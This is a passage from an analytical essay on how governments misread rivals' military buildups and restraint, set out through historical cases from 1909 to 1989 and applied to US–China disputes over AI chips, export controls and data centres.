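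Surveys of random citizens are also little help in learning who takes part in foreign policy decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict the more hawks dominated the discussion, even after controlling for the president's own views. Two governments with the same human weaknesses could therefore react very differently to the same Chinese or American announcement, depending on which advisers their leaders had appointed.

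A survey also cannot establish that a particular leader misjudged a particular move. Experimenters know the true level of danger because they set it themselves, as Pomeroy did with his 10 per cent chance of attack. In a real crisis nobody knows the true figure, and historians can only estimate it later from what each government was planning and what the other believed at the time.

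## What happened when past rivals misread buildups and restraint?

Historians have enough records from a few past rivalries to compare what one government believed with what the other was doing. In the first four cases below, observers misread, or may have misread, a rival. In the fifth, they were slow but right to believe a rival who was cutting his forces.

### The naval scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build dreadnoughts, large battleships named after the one Britain launched in 1906. Germany followed a published timetable, so British officials thought they knew how many ships to expect. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April.

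Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the British Admiralty learned next. Captain Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed the story and reported that shipyards were collecting materials. In early 1909 Sir Trevor Dawson, who worked for the arms company Vickers and passed information to the Admiralty, went to look at a shipyard in Danzig. When he was refused entry, he walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw workers building the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a full year.

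The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, against 18 for Britain. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, gave Parliament a forecast in March 1909. The table compares his figures with the official list of German ships in Hansard (1912), the record of British parliamentary proceedings. His figures are taken from a hostile article from *The Economist* that appears in Papers Past's *The Naval Scare of 1909* (1912).

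| Date | McKenna's forecast | German dreadnoughts in commission |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1910 | 9 | 5 |
| Early 1911 | 13 | 5 |
| Spring 1912 | 17 | 9 (at the end of February) |

The German figures in the last column are high because they include ships that had only begun their official trials. Britain had completed 15 ships by the end of February 1912.

The reports of early orders were accurate. Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted in late March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started early to avoid laying off workers. Neither ship entered service early. Hansard (1911) records that McKenna accepted Tirpitz's explanation in February 1911. McKenna added that the large first payments for the German ships, which had also alarmed the Admiralty, reflected more expensive ships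 rather than faster building.

The Admiralty had probably heard the correct explanation before the scare began. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later claimed to have told Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a slump. Claims made after the event are suspect, but Fisher wrote to McKenna at the time attributing a reported extra dreadnought to slack work in the yards.

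By the following spring the Admiralty had several more sources, including an Argentine delegation that had toured the German yards. Most of them confirmed that work had begun early or that Germany had the factories to build quickly. None could show that the ships would be finished early. The Admiralty also knew much more about Krupp's excellent workshops than about what slowed German building, such as late deliveries of armour plate and hasty design changes. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship.

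Seligmann thinks the admirals were probably being prudent. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so once the admirals caught him doing it, they stopped believing his assurances about completion dates. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

The government had asked Parliament for four dreadnoughts and the power to prepare for four more if Germany's progress required them. In late March Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that Germany had declared it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. He accepted that the statement was made in good faith but pointed out that it did not bind Germany (Hansard, 1909). In July the government decided to build the extra four ships. In 1911 a member of Parliament was still asking why, since Britain would now have 20 ships in 1912 instead of 16 (Hansard, 1911). *The Economist*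 reckoned that British naval spending had risen by £12 million since 1908 while Germany's had risen by £3 million. It blamed arms makers for the panic, but Seligmann's evidence suggests that McKenna and the admirals sincerely believed the forecast.

Grey proposed that the British and German navies exchange shipbuilding figures through their attachés, because he thought assurances between ministries would never remove the suspicion. He called reported German fears of a British attack "a most wild apprehension". Like Acheson forty years later, he found it hard to imagine how his country looked to others.

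Britain's scare over the German fleet fits the spiral model only partly. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes a fleet designed from the start to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. The British were wrong about how fast Germany was building but had good reason to worry about its aims. Bönker doesn't think the naval race caused the decision for war in 1914, but he thinks it made both countries more hostile and gave diplomats less room to negotiate.

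### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally. The United States destroyed its stocks by about mid-1971, converted its facilities at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff to other uses, and invited minister-level Soviet officials to visit. A presentation from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes the officials' response as dismissive and disdainful.

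Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, and Moscow opposed it until 1971, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting 1972 convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provided for no routine inspections.

Soviet officials reportedly inferred that the American programme had continued in secret. They had some reason to think so, because American intelligence was using double agents during these years, including a general in Soviet military intelligence, to pass Moscow false reports of a secret programme. The conversion of Fort Detrick was a real act of restraint, but another part of the same government was working to make it look deceptive.

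The United States had ended its offensive programme, while the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own after signing the convention and came to run the largest in the world. According to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

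American deception cannot explain why the Soviet programme existed, because the programme dated from the 1920s. Soviet biologists also wanted money for genetic research, and generals with weapons to offer could help them get it. Even with accurate information about Fort Detrick, the Soviet leadership might still have cheated.

Western governments had the opposite problem. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a laboratory accident, but some prominent American scientists found the meat story plausible for years. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

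Much firmer evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. In March 1990, Britain and the United States jointly asked Moscow to end it, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Documents from the Politburo, the small group of Communist Party leaders who made the most important Soviet decisions, show that its members had been discussing the matter since 1986 under the label "Special Problems". By then the programme had continued for more than a decade despite a treaty banning it.

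### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, and its military counterpart began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. They called it RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Their officers in Western capitals worked from a list of signs to watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions he received in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991), with the historian Christopher Andrew.

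Moscow wanted its London officers to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. It also asked them to track the price paid to blood donors, since a government expecting casualties might need more blood. Nobody in Moscow seems to have known that British donors are unpaid.

A checklist like this can cause alarm even if observers count every sign correctly. Suppose it has 20 independent signs, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week for some harmless reason. At least one will appear in about 64 per cent of weeks (1 − 0.95^20), even though nobody is planning anything. By the mid-1980s the Soviet list had grown to nearly 300 signs. At the same rate, about 15 of them would appear in an average week.

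An analyst could correct for this by counting how often each sign appeared in peacetime, but that takes years. According to Gordievsky, the officers also reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, even though they thought the risk of an attack was small. Moscow then read the reports as confirmation and demanded more.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came two months after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and just before the United States was due to place new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence observed new message formats and periods of radio silence during the exercise. Some Soviet officers may have inferred that it was cover for a real attack, though NATO was not planning one. The Soviet air force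 put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret files, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. The board criticised American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and were partly putting on a show of fear to influence Western opinion.

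Simon Miles argues the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using records from the Soviet Union's former allies. He finds that Soviet-bloc intelligence services followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise, and that RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign in the Politburo records available to him that members discussed Able Archer at the time.

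These findings don't rule out a local scare, since an air force commander in East Germany could have prepared for an attack while the Politburo discussed other things. But the aircraft alert alone doesn't show that Moscow expected an attack, because a careful military might raise its readiness during any large exercise on its border. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill in hospital at the time. Many of the relevant Soviet military files are still closed, and there is only thin evidence for the stronger claim that the world came close to nuclear war that week.

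Leonard Perroots, the American general who ran air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. The advisory board thought this was lucky, since he did not know how worried the Soviets might be. When Gordievsky's reports reached Washington through the British, President Reagan was surprised that anyone could think he would attack. That November, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. He spoke in a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, although his advisers had already been planning a change before Able Archer.

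### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 war, American analysts mistook Iraq's abandoned weapons programmes for hidden ones, although Iraq was far too weak to rival the United States as Germany had rivalled Britain. Iraq had obstructed United Nations inspectors through most of the 1990s and failed to account for old stocks of chemical and biological agents. It had also tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. An informant known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and satellite pictures showed tanker trucks moving around suspected chemical sites.

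In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly inferred that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because they had earlier made the opposite mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme much more advanced than the agencies had suspected, and analysts were determined not to miss another violation.

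The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year, and given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. The tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, as specialists at the US Department of Energy had argued beforehand, and Curveball had made up his story.

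A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that even the trucks had a possible innocent explanation. American satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often in 2002, so some of the increase in activity that analysts saw may have come from having more pictures. A government that buys more satellite coverage of its rival's data centres could also mistake more pictures for more activity.

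Saddam Hussein had done much to cause the confusion by destroying weapons in secret, without inspectors or complete records, which made it almost impossible to prove later that they were gone. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. The Survey Group also concluded that he hoped to restart some of the programmes once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. Analysts who correctly judged him to be dangerous were still wrong about his weapons, because he was disarmed at the time.

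In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), Jervis examined the official inquiries into the failure and concluded that the analysts had made real errors but might not have reached the right answer without them. Given Iraq's record, active programmes were the most plausible explanation of the evidence. Better analysts would probably have reached much the same conclusion with less confidence, and admitted how much of it rested on inference rather than direct evidence.

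He especially criticized how analysts treated missing evidence. When searches turned up little, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, without asking what they would have expected to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. He also doubted that political pressure explained the central judgement, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had believed much the same. Pressure may still have made American officials more certain than they should have been.

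The American and British governments publicly justified the invasion of March 2003 mainly by their belief that Iraq had these weapons, though this was probably not their only reason. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding active programmes. Their results could have lowered confidence in that belief, but by then American leaders tended to see an empty site as further proof of concealment.

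### Gorbachev's cuts

On 7 December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He promised to do so whatever the West did. The cuts would include 10,000 tanks and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

American officials had not expected Gorbachev's speech. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that if his office had predicted it, people would have thought the office was mad. Some officials suspected a trick. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, said publicly that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Bush ordered a long policy review before responding.

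Gorbachev meant what he said, and Soviet units began to leave eastern Europe in 1989. Western observers came to believe him for several reasons, most of which had little to do with the speech. They could easily count the tanks leaving by train, and these were the tanks NATO had feared in a surprise attack. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units trained and equipped for river crossings. An army needs such units to advance across Germany but hardly needs them to defend its own territory.

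Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, and his army completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1989. Later that year he let communist governments in eastern Europe fall without sending troops. Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that acts like these reassured the West because an expansionist Soviet Union would have been unwilling to carry them out.

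Gorbachev also needed to save money. John Foster Dulles had used that explanation to dismiss Soviet troop cuts in the 1950s, and it was at least partly true in 1988. But it mattered less this time, because removing six tank divisions from central Europe made a surprise attack harder whatever the motive.

While Western officials were learning to trust Gorbachev about tanks, the Soviet Union was still running a secret biological programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The officials were right to believe him about his army, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that he was hiding nothing else. A modern government could likewise publish accurate figures for its largest data centres and hold back there while racing somewhere less visible.

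### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the facts that misled observers were accurate. The keel in Danzig, the radio silence during Able Archer and the aluminium tubes were all real, but observers went wrong in inferring their purpose. Collecting more facts of the same kind did not help. Observers could not tell from another report of a German keel laid early when the ship would be ready, or from another lighted window in London what the people inside were planning.

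Rivals needed evidence that would look different depending on whether the harmless or the alarming explanation was true. In 1909 that meant progress at the slowest stage of shipbuilding, such as the delivery of armour and gun turrets. For Able Archer it might have been whether NATO was moving real warheads out of storage and dispersing its aircraft, since an exercise on paper needs neither. For Iraq it would have been proof that the weapons were destroyed in 1991, but Saddam had thrown that proof away. In the biological case, foreign scientists would have needed access to the laboratories and the people who worked in them.

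Some of these observations depend on the rival's cooperation. McKenna amended his forecast in March 1909, thirteen days after making it, but his only evidence was a German statement of intent. Germany did not give Britain official completion dates until late 1910, after Britain had ordered the extra ships. Governments seldom offer such information early because they tend to think their intentions are already obvious. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that few governments had seriously tried to reconstruct how their rivals see the world, though one might expect every government to have an office for it.

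Historians study the 1909 scare and Iraq because the forecasts were wrong and the consequences were large, so these cases can show how a misreading happens but not how often misreadings occur. Jervis similarly complained in 1968 that spiral theorists ignored the many cases in which standing up to a rival had worked. In his study of Iraq, he criticised the official inquiries for making too few comparisons, since analysts may follow the same habits when they are right.

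The bias runs in both directions. A different list of famous failures, such as Pearl Harbor, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, would suggest that governments are too slow to take alarm. False alarms may also be harder to discover than missed violations, which tend to come to light when the other side attacks or a defector talks. A false alarm can lead a state to arm, its rival to arm in response, and everyone to conclude that the original suspicion was correct.

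Knowing how a case ended also makes the mistake look more foolish than it was. Jervis pointed out that the evidence available at the time may have supported the wrong view at least as strongly as the right one. A fairer test would select ambiguous moves without regard to how they turned out, then count how often governments read them correctly.

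## How have Washington and Beijing read each other's AI moves?

Nobody can yet check whether Washington and Beijing have read each other's recent AI policies correctly, the way historians could check Britain's forecasts against the number of battleships Germany finished. The files that would show what American and Chinese leaders intended are still secret. But both governments explain their own moves in public and comment on each other's, so outsiders can at least see whether each allows for harmless explanations of what the other does.

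Public comments don't always show what the speaker believes. A Chinese spokesman who says a US chip rule is meant to hold China back may believe it, or he may be bargaining. Americans also learn much of what they know about Chinese views from other Americans, so it matters whether an account of those views comes from a Chinese source or an American one.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. The next year it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, described the games as a way to test learning methods that might later help scientists.

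Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao (2025) as finding that these researchers "consistently drew connections" between the two.

The obvious harmless explanation was that Google wanted talented researchers and good publicity. Its relationship with the Pentagon was also uneasy, and in 2018, after staff protests, it decided not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage. The Chinese researchers probably overestimated how much of DeepMind's work the American military could use.

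Chinese military researchers' view of AlphaGo has since become more accurate. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has given four American AI developers, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, awards of up to $200 million. Even an independent company can sell its government a powerful system. But it is military researchers' job to think about foreign weapons, so their reaction to AlphaGo does not show what Chinese leaders thought of it.

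### Controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The department said it wanted to limit Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

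The Chinese foreign ministry rejected this explanation from the start. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said in October 2022 that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Beijing had some reason to suspect that the aim was not only military. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in certain basic technologies the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

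*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the military justification was mistaken because the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the army. Such links are hard for outsiders to check, and a civilian company can start selling to an army later, as American ones have done. The two accounts of the rules are compatible because the same chips run chatbots and military software. A government that wants to slow a rival's military AI will therefore slow much of its civilian AI too, whether or not it means to.

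The controls have not moved steadily in one direction.

| Date | American action | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips and countries covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
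| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Tighter in practice |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Some of these steps had stated aims that went beyond China. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule's goal as keeping advanced models from malicious actors while giving responsible foreign buyers access to them. After the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, Chinese companies may have been able to get advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. When the Commerce Department issued its guidance in May 2026, a spokesperson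 told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements dating from 2023. For a Chinese company that had been getting chips through such subsidiaries, the clarification would have had much the same effect as a new restriction.

The United States attached strict conditions when it eased its limits on chip exports to China in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, exporters had to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote access. Still, a government set on denying China every advanced chip would not have allowed these sales.

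Chinese officials' descriptions of American policy seem to have changed much less than the policy itself. In November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry.

### The rule of November 2026

Guo was responding to a rule the Commerce Department had issued the day before, on 16 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, so they could use the computing power without importing anything. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will provide significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China.

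The department said it wanted to spread American technology for legitimate commercial uses while protecting national security. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the rule exempts some of the recommendation systems that online shops and social media platforms use. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence.

Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He did not mention the exemptions in the remarks Xinhua carried. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to settle the matter through consultation.

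The complaint about common understandings had some basis. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals to the United States. American officials had been complaining that Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each government could believe that the other had broken the bargain first, and because this part was unwritten, neither could easily prove its case.

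Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it overseas, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. An American official would see these figures as the size of a loophole, while a Chinese official would see them as the share of the country's AI industry that Washington is trying to shut down.

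The announcement came three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. A suspicious reader in Beijing might see the timing as deliberate pressure, but quarrels inside the American government could also explain it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the rule, while the Commerce Department was facing criticism in Congress for letting too many chips reach China.

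Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, noticed these quarrels. He said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that the department had issued the rule hastily and that departmental power struggles and domestic politics were driving American policy. Jervis thought outsiders usually miss such bargaining. But Chen still described the policy as technological containment, so seeing that a rival is divided does not necessarily make it look less hostile.

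Beijing then responded calmly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Xi spoke of the need to manage differences. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. Chinese leaders wanted to keep a trade truce that was due to expire in January, and they could retaliate later, so their calm doesn't mean they had accepted the American explanation.

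### Manhattan Projects

American officials have sometimes invited suspicion by comparing their AI plans to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, said China was racing towards AGI too.

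On 21 January 2025, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI said the project would create jobs, secure American leadership in AI and help protect the United States and its allies. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In his order, Trump called the effort comparable in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project.

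The commission's recommendation, Stargate and the Genesis Mission all have harmless explanations. The commission can only advise Congress, which did not have to follow its recommendation. OpenAI needed Stargate's data centres for its customers, and calling a project vital to the nation helps a company seeking investors and building permits. Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI, said the day after the announcement that Stargate's backers didn't have the money. The Genesis Mission may be mainly the science programme it is presented as, with an impressive historical comparison added.

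Chinese officials seem to have complained about these projects much less than about chip controls, perhaps because China is building data centres too. The clearest Chinese reading, by Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concerns American language more than any one project. Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) says that official American calls to win the AI race showed that AI had become part of the main contest between the two powers. According to the essay, Chinese people widely believe that American talk of security hides an intention to contain China.

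This interpretation rests on taking American officials at their word, which is usually reasonable. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, made a similar point about companies. He argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure" (reported in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese military researchers had to infer a link between AlphaGo and American power, but by 2025 American companies and officials were openly linking AI to American power themselves.

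### Location checks and backdoors

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. Its stated purpose was to stop smuggling. One method is for a server at a known place to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing that was supposed to be in Singapore would need about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The check does not require anyone to see what the chip is computing.

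That July, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks from "backdoors", hidden ways to access or control a chip. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking features and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

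The regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and a bill does not prove that a feature already exists. But a location check needs software that Nvidia controls and Chinese customers can't fully inspect, and a suspicious engineer would ask what else that software could do. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted routers being shipped to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in them.

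Beijing may have had other reasons to question the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security investigation could help persuade them. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had also said on television in July that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. American officials could call the renewed sales a concession, but Lutnick had described them as a way to keep China dependent.

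### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement. R1 performed almost as well as the best American reasoning models, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, said it believed in open research. It may also have wanted to attract users and good engineers.

A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked Americans in 1957. Trump said R1 should be a wake-up call for American industry, but also that a cheaper way of making AI could be good. His reaction was fairly calm, since he treated DeepSeek as a competitor.

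A House of Representatives committee on China was much more alarmed. Its April 2025 report called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security and accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models and relying on restricted chips. Some of these charges could be true even if DeepSeek released R1 for commercial reasons, because they concern the company's behavior and are little evidence of whether the Chinese government planned the release.

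Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, took a different view. The Cairo Review reports that in May 2025 he said people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that it was not a threat, though it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. His assessment was calm, but it also supported keeping the export controls. The essay treats DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls had not stopped Chinese companies, so people on both sides of the argument over controls could find support in the same model.

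American suspicion of copying grew in 2026. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, or train new models on the answers of more advanced ones. The Los Angeles Times noted that the White House did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. The White House was careful to distinguish companies from their government, and Jervis thought officials often fail to make that kind of distinction.

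It did little to soften the Chinese response. Guo called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September the NSA and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington wanted a monopoly. Distillation is common, but that does not show whether Chinese companies had permission to use American models this way.

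### Data centres in the desert

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, most of them at a single site in Xinjiang. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, but did not establish how the companies would get the chips. xAI had put a similar number into one site in Memphis in 2024.

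People familiar with American investigations doubted that China had nearly as many restricted chips as companies' plans for Xinjiang called for, and Bloomberg reported one estimate of about 25,000 in the whole country. The plans could look like the start of a large concealed effort, but companies also had reasons to announce more than they could build. Xinjiang has cheap land and plenty of wind and solar power, and its local governments were eager for investment.

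MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of China's new AI data centres were idle, citing Chinese reports that as much as 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused. Local governments had encouraged a building boom, and some investors with little AI experience joined it for the subsidies. Many of the new sites were also too far from customers to provide fast responses.

The reports of new plans and idle data centres are compatible, because a company can want the newest Nvidia chips while older or poorly connected ones elsewhere sit unused. But the idle centres make it harder to treat every new building as part of a single national plan, since a government carefully directing its compute towards AGI would not have left so much of it unused.

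Some Americans still doubt Beijing when it says it is concentrating on practical uses of AI, such as robots and factory automation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI world can't believe that China isn't also focused on AGI. He said they wonder whether the talk of applications is a "fake out" for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sheehan was describing their doubts, not claiming that such a programme exists.

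Sullivan thought the Chinese position was largely sincere, and that Chinese officials took AGI less seriously than Americans did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, was more sceptical. He argued that China had not fallen behind by choice, noting that the heads of its leading laboratories complain openly about their shortage of compute. Both could be partly right, because a company may want to build AGI while its government prioritises factories.

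### Geneva, 2024

Offers of restraint can arouse as much suspicion as a buildup. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

Sullivan later explained this by saying that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". His description alone doesn't show what they believed, but China's official account of the meeting gives it some support. That account says that the two sides exchanged views on the risks of AI, and that China stated its firm position on American restrictions against it. The American account says that Washington raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Each delegation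 apparently used a meeting about shared dangers to complain about the other.

The Chinese delegates may not have suspected a trap. If they thought that runaway AI was a remote danger and that losing access to chips was an immediate one, it made sense to talk about chips. Another explanation, from Xiao Qian, is that Western security officials often expect agreements to create trust, while Chinese officials tend to want trust first. This is a broad generalisation, but if it is true, a Chinese refusal to discuss limits may be ordinary caution that Americans mistake for a lack of interest.

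Americans also suspect a trap. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind the United States to win concessions. Washington came to regret China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era agreement on hacking. Remler wanted American negotiators to approach AI talks with "clear-eyed expectations". Americans who remember those earlier agreements may see a Chinese statement about lagging behind as a bargaining tactic, even if it is accurate.

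Despite this suspicion, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise did not require either side to give up chips or stop training a model, so it was hard to see how it could be a trap.

### The calls to slow down

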